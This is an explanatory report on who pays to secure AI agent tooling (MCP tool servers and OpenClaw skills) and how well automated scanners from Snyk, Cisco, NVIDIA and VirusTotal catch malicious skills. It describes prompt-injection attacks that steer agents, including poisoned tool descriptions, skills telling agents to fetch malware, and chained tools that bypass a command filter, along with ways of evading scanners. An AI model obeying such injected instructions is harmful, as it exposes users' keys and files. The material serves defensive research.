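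Anthropic has paid for some of this testing. An older security policy in the Model Context Protocol repository of example servers mentions a bug bounty for the SDKs that Anthropic maintained, but excludes the example servers because they were meant for teaching. A newer version, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, directs reports about the SDKs to GitHub and doesn't mention a bounty. It also says that vulnerability reports about the example servers are no longer accepted. That saves the maintainers work, but developers learn from those examples and may copy their mistakes.

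Like OpenClaw, the MCP project lists behaviour it does not consider a flaw. A tool server that a user runs on their own computer can already run any code there, so the project rejects reports that the server could crash or freeze the program that started it, unless an attacker could do the same over a network. The rule is sensible for SDK developers, who cannot make a hostile program safe, but it leaves users to find out whether a server is hostile before they start it.

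An outside audit of the SDKs would be cheap compared with the dues. The OpenSSL audit of 2023 cost $127,000, less than a single Gold membership. An audit would also be timely because the protocol had its largest revision so far in July 2026. The new version no longer keeps a continuous session between the agent and a remote server, so developers have to store and protect session information in other ways. Tests of the old session code can't show whether those new methods are safe.

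### Who gets backers

OpenClaw's fame brings it free testing as well as donations. Steinberger complains that every CVE number for an OpenClaw flaw is a "career trophy", but this also means that skilled people look for flaws without charging him. Koc's interest in security led to a job. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites work on OpenClaw and its skills by several university groups and by the security companies Snyk, Trend Micro and VirusTotal.

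Companies also help projects that matter to their business. Tencent, NVIDIA and Microsoft have products or customers that depend on OpenClaw, and the Agentic AI Foundation's members want a say in a standard that their own products use. A tool server with one maintainer could hold the password to a company's mailbox, but it may have only a few hundred users, none with enough at stake to lend it an engineer.

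Some of the money does help smaller authors. Tencent's maintainers work on ClawHub, where other people publish skills, and a safer SDK helps everyone who builds a server with it. But an SDK audit would not have caught the command injection flaw in ios-simulator-mcp, because finding it required reading the server's own code.

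## Why do security companies scan agent software for free?

Security companies check thousands of tool servers and skills that no sponsor would pay to audit. They usually offer the basic check for free because it helps them sell something else. Snyk's Agent Scan, for example, went from a start-up's free program to part of a large company's paid service in little over a year.

### From MCP-Scan to Agent Scan

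Invariant Labs, a start-up from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, released the program as MCP-Scan in April 2025. The company had recently shown how a poisoned tool description could redirect a user's email, and MCP-Scan looked for similar descriptions. Anyone could run it with one command and no account. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) also invited readers to sign up for Guardrails, a security platform that would do more than scanning, so the free program helped advertise Guardrails from the start.

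Ten weeks later Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, announced that it had bought Invariant for an undisclosed price (Snyk, 2025). The deal gave Snyk Guardrails, MCP-Scan and the researchers behind the AgentDojo attacks. In October 2025 Snyk made MCP-Scan a component of Evo, its new commercial platform for securing AI (Snyk, 2025). It later extended the scanner to skills and renamed it Agent Scan.

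Agent Scan's code is still open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but much of the analysis runs on a Snyk service that users can't read or change. The program runs some checks on the user's computer and sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk's servers for the others. Users therefore need a Snyk account and a token, a secret code that identifies the account.

Snyk limits free use, though it doesn't state all the limits clearly. Real Python's *Snyk AI* says the free plan allows a fixed number of tests a month. The limits in Snyk's *Usage settings* include 400 tests of open-source dependencies and 100 of a customer's own code. But Snyk's *What counts as a test?* defines tests only for its older products and doesn't mention Agent Scan. The firmest limit is on large-scale scanning through the ordinary service. Snyk treats this as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible.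 A registry that wants to show the results must request a separate service, which isn't on Snyk's published price list.

### What companies pay for

One developer can run a scan and read the report, but a company with 500 developers wants to know what all of them have installed and to stop an agent before it does something dangerous. Snyk's *Agentic Development Security (ADS)* describes a paid product that lists the tool servers and skills on employees' machines, checks each agent's actions against the company's policy before they run, and scans the code that agents write. Agent Scan can also run in the background and report to a central security team.

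Snyk charges one credit a day for each active machine (Snyk, 2026), and *AI Security that scales with how you build* prices a credit at $1. A machine counts as active on any day it completes a scan or Snyk's software records an agent about to use a tool. A company with 500 machines, each active 230 days a year, would pay $115,000 a year at the list price. Large customers have to ask Snyk for a quote, so some may pay less.

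The same $115,000 would buy five audits at Alpha-Omega's average price of about $20,000. The company would learn a lot about five projects, but nothing about the other servers its developers had installed. A company that wants to know where it is exposed will probably find the subscription more useful, even though nobody reads the code of any of those servers closely.

Snyk sells a deeper test for $4,000, in which its AI agents attack a single web application and the services it calls. The price includes retesting after the customer fixes a flaw. Snyk stops the test when the AI models have used about $2,000 worth of computing and recommends a second paid test if parts of the application need more work. The customer chooses the target and will normally choose its own application rather than a free tool server that thousands of others use.

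### What Snyk gets from free users

Some free users work for companies that could become customers. A developer who finds a malicious skill with Agent Scan may well recommend Snyk when their employer wants to check every machine. Snyk also lets open-source maintainers start using its wider platform for free, which gives them a reason to learn its tools.

Free users also supply data. Invariant said from the beginning that it collected tool descriptions and records of how they changed for security research. Such records help catch descriptions that change after approval, because a company whose scanner has many users can detect the change across many machines, which one maintainer can't do. Snyk says that Agent Scan does not record what passes through the tools, so a scan of the agent in the email example would not give Snyk the supplier's messages. But tool descriptions can be sensitive too.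 An outsider can learn something about how a company works from a tool called "approve refunds over $10,000".

Security companies can use data about their users as publicity. When Snyk (2026) launched its paid product in June, it published figures from nearly 9,700 developers' environments. More than half of the developers had tool servers installed, and one in twelve of those developers had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Snyk did not say how many of the environments belonged to free users. It used the figures to argue that companies needed the product, and SiliconANGLE's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to police AI coding agents* (2026) covered the launch the same day.

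Snyk's name also appears inside registries. The skills catalogue skills.sh labels skills "Pass" or "Fail" with the words "Audited by Snyk". In March 2026 a skill for configuring limits on web traffic failed, according to skills.sh's *a6-plugin-limit-req* (2026). Its instructions contained an example command with the password "secret" written into it, and Snyk was concerned that an agent following the example would put a user's real password there. This is a bad habit worth correcting, but it does not mean the author was trying to steal anything. Someone who reads only the red label could easily think so. The word "audited" may also mislead, because the label appears to come from an automated scan, not from experts who worked with the author.

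### Cisco gives away more of the scanner

Cisco, the networking company, sells a security product called AI Defense. Six months after launching it, Cisco released MCP Scanner, a free program for checking tool servers. Keys for AI Defense and for an outside language model are both optional, so a user can run the scanner without a Cisco account. Without either key, the scanner relies on pattern-matching rules, and users can add their own. Users who also want Cisco's own analysis need AI Defense.

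Cisco also offers free scanners for skills, model files and the messages that agents send each other. DefenseClaw combines several of these scanners and checks each component before allowing it to run. DefenseClaw can send its records to Splunk, a monitoring product that Cisco owns (Cankurt, 2026, *Cisco DefenseClaw*). A company that adopts the free program may therefore have to pay to store more data in Splunk.

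NVIDIA gives away a similar program for skills, SkillSpector. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* compares it with Cisco's and finds that both look for known patterns, analyse the structure of the code and can also use a language model to review the skill. NVIDIA mainly sells chips for running AI models, so it presumably benefits if companies feel safe enough to run more agents, whether or not they buy any security product.

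### VirusTotal and ClawHub

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, scans every skill on ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, and VirusTotal and OpenClaw announced a partnership within days.

According to OpenClaw, when somebody publishes a skill, ClawHub packs its files into a bundle and calculates a checksum. If VirusTotal has already analysed a bundle with the same checksum, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the bundle to VirusTotal, where a program based on Google's Gemini model reads the skill's instructions and any scripts. ClawHub approves the skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It repeats the check every day in case a harmless skill becomes dangerous.

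OpenClaw thanks VirusTotal in its announcement but does not mention a payment in either direction, so it is unclear whether money changes hands. VirusTotal has reasons to scan for free, since security teams pay for access to its collection of files and verdicts, and ClawHub gives it a steady supply of new files. Every skill's page also links to a VirusTotal report. In June, VirusTotal (2026) released free plug-ins for OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent program. The plug-ins automatically submit compiled programs, which VirusTotal can then study, but they never upload scripts or text automatically, and they exclude files likely to contain passwords or keys.

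The maintainers warned that the scan was not "a silver bullet". A skill can contain harmful instructions for an agent, written in ordinary language, without containing code that resembles known malware. But the arrangement gives ClawHub a daily check of its entire catalogue, which a foundation with six engineers could hardly do by hand.

### How much money is involved

Security companies have far more money than the sponsors of open-source audits, although the available figures mostly cover cybersecurity in general. In October 2026 the email security company Proofpoint agreed to pay $6.3 billion in cash for Varonis, which protects companies' data. *Proofpoint to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion* (Otto, 2026) describes both companies as racing to secure AI agents on corporate networks. The price is about 500 times the $12.5 million that AI and technology companies gave Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF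 in March. But many Varonis customers bought its products for reasons other than agents, so only part of the price reflects expectations about agents.

The purchase of Invariant was an early example of a common kind of deal. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* described security companies' purchases of AI specialists as a theme of 2026 (Palmer, 2026) and counted 37 cybersecurity deals of all kinds in October (Kovacs, 2026). AI labs are buying security companies too, and the roundup reported that Anthropic acquired a security start-up that month (Coker, 2026). A free scanner that becomes well known can therefore pay off for a young company's founders even if few users ever subscribe, because a larger company may buy the business.

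Snyk has substantial revenue but is under pressure. Asplund (2026), in *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY*, estimates that its subscriptions were worth $326 million a year in February 2026, only 7% more than a year earlier. Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* (2026) reports that Snyk's valuation had fallen from $8.6 billion to $7.4 billion, and that investors preferred companies founded in the age of AI. Snyk's reputation also suffered in February, when Anthropic added a search for security flaws to its coding agent. By October Snyk had laid off more than 200 people, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026).

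Snyk hopes that new businesses, including agent security, will restore its growth. It therefore has a good reason to keep improving Agent Scan, but also a reason to move the most useful functions into the product it sells.

### Warnings sell better than repairs

Security companies partly solve the shared-audit problem by splitting an audit's cost among many customers. In the earlier invented example, none of the 1,000 companies would buy the $40,000 audit alone, but a security company could sell each one a $100 subscription, collect $100,000 and examine the server once.

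Free scanning works as a business only because the security company keeps the results from people who haven't paid. If the company helped a maintainer fix a free tool server, everyone would be safer, including companies with no subscription. Warning customers to remove the server protects only those customers, and it costs less than writing a fix. So a security company may have little commercial reason to repair the server, even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

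The subscription also gives Snyk a reason to check many servers rather than examine a few in depth. Snyk found more than 80 tool servers running at once in some developers' environments, and a customer with such a developer wants all of them checked. Snyk charges $1 per machine per day, which would buy nine seconds of an expert's time at the rate Trail of Bits charged for the OpenSSL audit, about $400 an hour. Snyk can spread the cost of examining a popular server over many customers, but an unusual server on one machine will get little more than an automated check.

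Some companies have begun to sell repairs. In June 2026 the security company Aikido bought Root, which patches open-source software without making customers move to a newer version (Riley, 2026, *Aikido acquires Root to patch open-source software without forced upgrades*). This could be valuable to a company that has pinned its tool servers to old versions for safety. Other users would benefit only if the patches also reached the original projects, and a company that sells patches has a reason to keep some for its customers.

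Security companies also gain from large, frightening numbers. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. But 335 of the 341 belonged to a single campaign. Without it, Koi would have found six malicious skills among roughly 2,500, or about one in 400. The one-in-eight figure was accurate for the catalogue that day, but it is a poor guide to how many skill authors are criminals or how dangerous ClawHub would be without that campaign.

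Snyk's figure of one developer in twelve needs similar care, because it counts what a scanner flagged, and scanners make mistakes. A finding could be a hostile instruction, an ordinary flaw or careless handling of a password, and these call for different responses. However, a company can profit only so much from alarm, because customers who get too many false warnings stop reading them and may stop paying.

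### What cheap checks are good for

A cheap check could catch most of the malicious skills in those February counts. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes one account that published more than 300 infected skills under names such as "Yahoo Finance". The attackers often made the skills look harmless, but included instructions for the agent to download and run other programs, including Atomic Stealer, a well-known Trojan for Macs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that one publisher had put identical malicious code in most of its skills. Once a scanner recognises such code in one skill, it can find the other copies at almost no cost.

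People could not do this by hand. If an expert spent only half an hour on each of the 2,857 skills, reading this one registry once would take more than 1,400 hours and cost about $570,000 at the OpenSSL rate, almost half of what Alpha-Omega spent on all its audits in 2025. ClawHub repeats its automated check every day. A sponsor would have little reason to pay experts to look for known Trojans when a program can do it.

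Free scanning also helps people who have never heard of the scanner. Unit 42 reports that early findings about malicious skills led ClawHub to partner with VirusTotal, and that ClawHub has since removed those skills or marked them as malicious. Security companies also report flaws to developers, partly because publishing a discovery brings them attention. Invariant, for example, drew wide notice for finding a weakness in GitHub's own tool server shortly before Snyk bought Invariant. Such publicity can get a serious flaw fixed for every user.

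### When the owner changes the terms

A free scanner can change a lot after its developer finds a buyer. Snyk kept MCP-Scan free of an account for some time after the purchase. PyPI's *mcp-scan* preserves the description of version 0.4.2, from early 2026, which differs from the current Agent Scan in several ways:

| | MCP-Scan 0.4.2 | Agent Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Not needed | Snyk account and token |
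| Live monitoring of an agent's tool calls | Free, on the user's own computer | Part of the paid product |
| Rules for blocking dangerous calls | Free | Part of the paid product |
| Results for a registry | Help on request | Separate service; bulk use of the ordinary one is banned |

Outsiders can no longer contribute code to Agent Scan either. Invariant had invited contributions in 2025, but the project was already closed to them by version 0.4.2. Snyk may have ordinary reasons for the changes, since running an analysis service costs money, accounts help prevent abuse, and somebody has to review every contribution. But a volunteer who had built their defences around the free monitoring would now have to replace it, pay for it or stay on an old version.

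The open licence gives users some protection. They may keep version 0.4.2 and adapt it, and its monitoring runs entirely on their own computer. But its scan of tool descriptions relies partly on Invariant's servers, which Snyk now owns. Users can set the program to use a different server, but someone would have to build that server, pay to run it and keep up with new attacks. Cisco's scanner would remain more useful if Cisco stopped supporting it, because its pattern-matching rules work without an account, though they too would slowly go out of date.

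A registry is more exposed than a single user if Google withdraws VirusTotal or starts charging for it. ClawHub came to depend on the service when it began approving skills automatically based on VirusTotal's verdicts. It has since reduced that risk. According to Unit 42, ClawHub was using a second scanner, ClawScan, by the spring, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

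## How reliable are the automated scanners?

ClawHub runs several scanners on nearly every skill, and they usually disagree about which skills are dangerous. In tests on known malicious skills, some scanners caught almost none and others caught nine in ten. The scanners that caught the most also wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless skills.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

A rule-based scanner searches files for patterns its developers listed in advance, such as a command that deletes files or a password written into the code. Each match has a severity, and the scanner compares the matches with a threshold to reach a verdict. For example, one rule in Cisco's MCP Scanner looks for phrases like "tool will not work unless", which come from published attacks on tool descriptions. These checks are fast and give the same answer every time, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing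 different words.

A malware checker compares files with what security companies already know about malicious software. VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about seventy antivirus engines, looks up the web addresses in those files, and reports how many engines flagged a problem. This is a good way to find known Trojans, but not to find harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

Other scanners use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines this check with rules and produces a risk score and a list of concerns. VirusTotal also uses a Gemini program to read the instructions in ClawHub's skills. A model can recognise a hostile instruction in many wordings. But two models may reach different verdicts on the same skill, and an attacker can add text to the skill to try to change a model's verdict.

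ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, combines these methods. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of rules, along with information about where the skill came from, and the model labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. At the end of May 2026, 61.9% of skills were labeled clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

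### Missed attacks and false alarms

A scanner can miss a dangerous skill or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of dangerous skills it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills but also flags 10% of harmless ones. It will flag 18 malicious skills and 98 harmless ones, so only about one in six of its 116 warnings is correct. Its clean results are much more reliable. Only two of the 884 skills that pass are malicious, or about one in 440, compared with one in 50 before the scan.

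When malicious skills are rare, most warnings from even a good scanner are false alarms. The scanner's developers can reduce these by counting only the most severe matches, but the scanner will then miss more attacks.

### How often scanners agree

Three studies in 2026 compared the verdicts of several scanners on the same skills. The earliest, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), used data from March. It compared the three scanners whose results Skills.sh displays (Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub), Cisco's Skill Scanner and its own analysis with GPT-5.3. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and static rules on ClawHub at the end of May. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected the verdicts of VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and a language-model scanner from ClawHub three weeks later.

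| Study | Registry | Scanners | Skills | Flagged by at least one | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills.sh | 5 | 27,111 | 8,402 | 33 |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub | 3 | 67,453 | 35,600 | 468 |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub | 3 | 61,990 | 24,148 | 446 |

On Skills.sh, 72% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. In the May data from ClawHub, the share was 81.9%. Xiong and Zhang count 23,702 skills that at least one scanner flagged and at least one passed. The three scanners agreed on the other 38,288, but almost always because none of them had flagged the skill.

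Part of this disagreement arises because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of ClawHub's skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two did, it would also have flagged more than 23,000 that neither of them did. It is fairer to test whether the scanners agree more often than they would by chance. If they had flagged skills independently at those rates, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills. They actually flagged 468 of the same skills, which is nearly three times as many but still a tiny number. On a standard measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

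The scanners also flagged different kinds of skill. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills classified as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. These figures can't show which scanner was right, because ClawScan's model received the scanners' results before it classified the skills.

Two skills show why a single label can mislead. One copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan labeled it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. The other, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls a Roku television device. ClawScan labeled it suspicious because it can also take commands through Telegram, without clear checks on who sends them, and hardly mentions this.

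Koc is OpenClaw's chief architect, and several of his co-authors work for NVIDIA, so their paper also gives the scanner makers' side. They argue that the scanners disagree because each one examines a different part of a skill, not because the scanners are deficient. They describe SkillSpector's findings as advice about risk, not accusations, and say no registry should block or allow a skill based on one scanner's result alone. This is a fair account of how the tools differ, but scanners that examine different things can all be right or all be mostly wrong, and only comparing their results with correct answers can show which.

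### What people found when they checked

Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The readers decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that deserved human review, then discussed their disagreements. After weighting, the language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the readers thought needed review, with a false-positive rate of about 19%. VirusTotal had flagged 25%, with a false-positive rate of about 15%, and the rule-based scanner 22%, with a rate of about 5%.

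More worryingly, the readers thought 24% of the skills that had passed every scanner deserved a review. A concern could be about privacy or money and need not involve bad intent, so these skills were not necessarily malicious. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills, because the researchers needed exact copies of the files the scanners had examined and their archive dated from March. The percentages may therefore not apply to ClawHub as a whole.

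To check the warnings, Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as serious risks, and had a language model read part of the GitHub project around each one. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases still looked suspicious. A command that seems dangerous by itself may be normal in a project for managing servers, for example. Two reviewers then inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all harmless.

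That study probably makes the scanners look worse than they are. An attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project, and the model read at most three code files from each one. Still, the extra check cost only about $24 for 3,000 skills, so a registry could afford to run it on every serious warning before showing the warning to users.

### Tests on malicious skills

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious. Wang and colleagues took the skills and their labels from public datasets. Some of the attacks came from real registries, and researchers had written others for experiments. The evidence for the labels ranged from observed behaviour to human review. Wang and colleagues excluded 34 skills that some datasets had labelled malicious and others harmless.

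Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues published a smaller comparison in November, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). They tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, also using labels from earlier collections. Some of the skills labelled harmless came from a popular list that nobody had checked for security, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

| Scanner and setting | Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
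|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, high and critical alerts only | Wang and colleagues | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, medium alerts and above | Wang and colleagues | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| SkillSpector, language model off | Wang and colleagues | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| SkillFortify, medium alerts and above | Wang and colleagues | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
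| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |
| YARA, a general pattern-matching tool | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 82% |
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Truong-Le and colleagues | 33% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues' figures cover their whole collection. On a random fifth of it, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 6.5%, while SkillFortify, an open-source scanner, had a recall of 55.3% and a false-positive rate of 42.1%. SkillFortify was only slightly better than flagging half of all skills at random, which would give 50% on both measures.

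Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 6.4% of malicious skills in a test by Wang and colleagues and 91% in one by Truong-Le and colleagues. The alert threshold explains some of the difference, because Truong-Le's team counted a single alert of any severity as a warning. But when Wang's team included medium alerts, the share caught rose only to 12.7%. Wang's team gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, so the scanners could not detect malicious code in separate scripts. The two tests also used different attacks. Neither figure is a general measure of the scanner's recall, and a buyer who sees either one in an advertisement should ask about the test settings.

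The result for SkillSpector is even less representative of normal use, because Wang and colleagues ran it offline with its language model switched off. This removed the part meant to judge a skill's purpose.

Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always improve its results. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the optional model in Cisco's scanner, it caught five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more harmless ones. They used Qwen3:8B, a small model that runs on local hardware, and a stronger one might have done better.

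Wang and colleagues also trained simple programs to recognise malicious skills by their wording. The best one caught 96% of malicious skills both in familiar datasets and in datasets it had not seen in training, but the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged rose from 9% in the familiar datasets to 62% in the new ones. It had partly learned the style of harmless skills in particular collections, so it flagged harmless skills written in other styles. A company that tests its scanner on the same kind of data it used to build it can therefore publish an excellent score that the scanner won't match on a real registry.

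### Tests on tool servers

Scanners that read only a tool server's descriptions can miss attacks, because the server's code can do things the descriptions don't mention. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 31 real tool servers by hand to imitate an attacker who had taken over the package. They ran an agent with each altered server and recorded whether the attack took effect.

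Version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner, running offline with only its pattern-matching rules, flagged the server in 15.9% of the 731 sessions where an attack worked. In this mode it could not have caught most of the tampering, because it read only the tool descriptions, and 52 of the 82 altered versions had exactly the same descriptions as the original. Other versions had hostile descriptions but used new wording. One claimed that compliance rules required the agent to open the user's private login key before reading any file.

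The scanner also flagged 16.3% of the sessions without a successful attack, which would make it no better than chance. This figure slightly overstates its false alarms, because some of those sessions used a tampered server whose attack never took effect, and a correct warning about the server counted as a false alarm. This counting problem doesn't affect the scanner's low recall.

An earlier test gave a similar result for MCP-Scan, the program that became Snyk's Agent Scan. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-Scan detected four, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. Invariant Labs had built it mainly to detect those. Snyk has changed the program a lot since then, and none of the accuracy tests described here covers the current version. Truong-Le and colleagues left Agent Scan out because they considered it a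 tool for finding prompt injection and vulnerabilities, not malware.

Watching a program run can reveal behavior that its description doesn't mention. King and colleagues trained detectors on records of the files that tools opened and the connections they made. One detector caught 92% of the successful attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.8%, but it had been trained on other sessions from the same experiment. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes and gave the records to a language model. The model caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms when it had only the skills' text, compared with 63 caught and five false alarms when it also had the sandbox records.

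Both teams tested their own systems, so outsiders should repeat the work before anyone relies on the numbers. The monitoring also has to suit agents. King and colleagues tried the standard rules of Falco, a popular open-source monitor for servers, and the rules flagged every session, harmless or not. They treat starting a command shell as a warning sign, but coding agents do that routinely.

### Malicious and vulnerable are different questions

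A tool server can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool blocks any command containing "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to save a script containing "rm", then use the second to run it. The second tool checks the text of the request but not the script's contents, so the script runs and deletes the files.

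A server can contain no malware and still have tools that an attacker could combine to do harm. A malware checker would correctly pass such a server, and a rule that examined each tool separately could also miss the problem. Zha and colleagues built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, that uses a language model to generate possible ways an attacker might combine a server's tools, then applies fixed checks to discard the implausible ones. It produced 27,123 reports about 10,121 servers, and 31% of the reports involved more than one tool.

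The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the scanner's unconfirmed reports in a sandbox and succeeded with 124, or 83%. This figure is the scanner's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. The precision is high for an automated tool, and higher than that of the other scanners the researchers tried on the same 100 servers. One report, about a widely used server for controlling web browsers, was at first ruled out of scope, but a later patch fixed the behaviour it described.

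A user who wants to avoid both malware and careless programming therefore needs at least two kinds of scan. A clean malware scan is very little evidence that a stranger couldn't take over the server.

### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on the scanner's error rates and on how common malicious skills are. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 skills are malicious, so a randomly chosen skill has a 2% chance of being malicious. With Cisco's Skill Scanner set to count only severe alerts, and the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured, a skill that passes still has a 1.9% chance of being malicious, so the result gives the user almost no new information.

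If any alert counts, the chance falls to 0.4%, based on the rates from Truong-Le and colleagues. But the scanner would reject about 557 of the 1,000 skills, 539 of them harmless.

Someone also has to pay experts to review the warnings. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills suspicious in May. At half an hour per skill and the OpenSSL hourly rate, reviewing them would cost roughly $5.1 million, four times what Alpha-Omega spent on all its audits in 2025. Even if scanning is free, a registry that can't afford expert review must either block many useful skills or leave users to interpret the labels.

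Anyone can download Cisco's scanner, so an attacker can also keep rewriting a skill until it passes and only then publish it. Copied attacks, like those on ClawHub in February, are much easier to catch.

A clean scan is good evidence that a skill doesn't contain well-known malware, provided the scanner examined all its files. It is weak evidence that the skill contains no newly written attacks, that later versions will be safe, or that the skill is safe to combine with other servers.

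An audit can find different problems from a scan. The vLLM auditors, for example, could recognise the flaw in the software's key check because they knew what the check was supposed to protect. For a tool server that will hold the password to a company's mailbox, a user could reasonably run two free scanners and reject the server if either finds known malware. If both scans are clean, someone still needs to read the code that determines whose requests the server carries out.

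## When AI finds flaws cheaply, who pays to check and fix them?

AI models can now do much of that reading. A model can search a large program in a few hours and report many flaws, most of them real. But people still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and publish it, which now takes far more human time than the search.

The change also shifts the burden from sponsors to maintainers. As an invented example, suppose an expert needs 25 hours to find a flaw, and a maintainer needs one hour to confirm it and eight to fix it. A sponsor who pays for 250 hours of searching gives the maintainers ten flaws, which take 90 hours to confirm and fix. If a model finds 100 flaws in the same program in an afternoon, the search costs almost nothing, but the maintainers have 900 hours of work, more than five months for one person working full time.

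### From 37,966 suspected flaws to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. The models include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations because attackers could misuse it. Anthropic (2026) lists these totals for the year to 2 November:

| What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flagged them as candidates | 37,966 |
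| Outside security firms reviewed them | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed them as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after that review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers answered the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model finds, before anyone checks it. Anthropic has engaged six firms to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report.

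There is also a backlog after the review. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more flaws than maintainers had received in checked reports. Some of these duplicated known flaws or were bugs that a maintainer was unlikely to fix. But Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

Altogether, maintainers of 680 projects received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws. The share is low partly because Anthropic counts a report as soon as it sends it, so the total includes flaws that maintainers have had little time to fix. Several serious flaws it recorded on 31 October were already listed as reported two days later.

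Maintainers' time is a more lasting limit. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for converting images, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). At that pace, reading all 5,087 reports would take between 2,500 and 5,100 hours. That time would cost $1 million to $2 million at the rate Trail of Bits charged for the OpenSSL audit, not including the time needed to write fixes.

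The 12% also mixes two kinds of report. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms, which need no patch. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that the firms had checked, maintainers would have patched only about a third of the checked flaws.

Some maintainers also spent time on more than one report of the same flaw. Anthropic's totals for reports and replies were lower in November than in October. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed many reported findings from the count because they turned out to duplicate its other findings.

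The patch count may be too low, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. The count also doesn't measure how many users have installed the patched versions.

### More real reports than people to read them

Anthropic is one of many senders of bug reports to open-source projects. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The agent software OpenClaw had made this worse by letting almost anyone set up an agent to search projects for bugs and report them. Many of the people who did this could not answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they had supposedly found.

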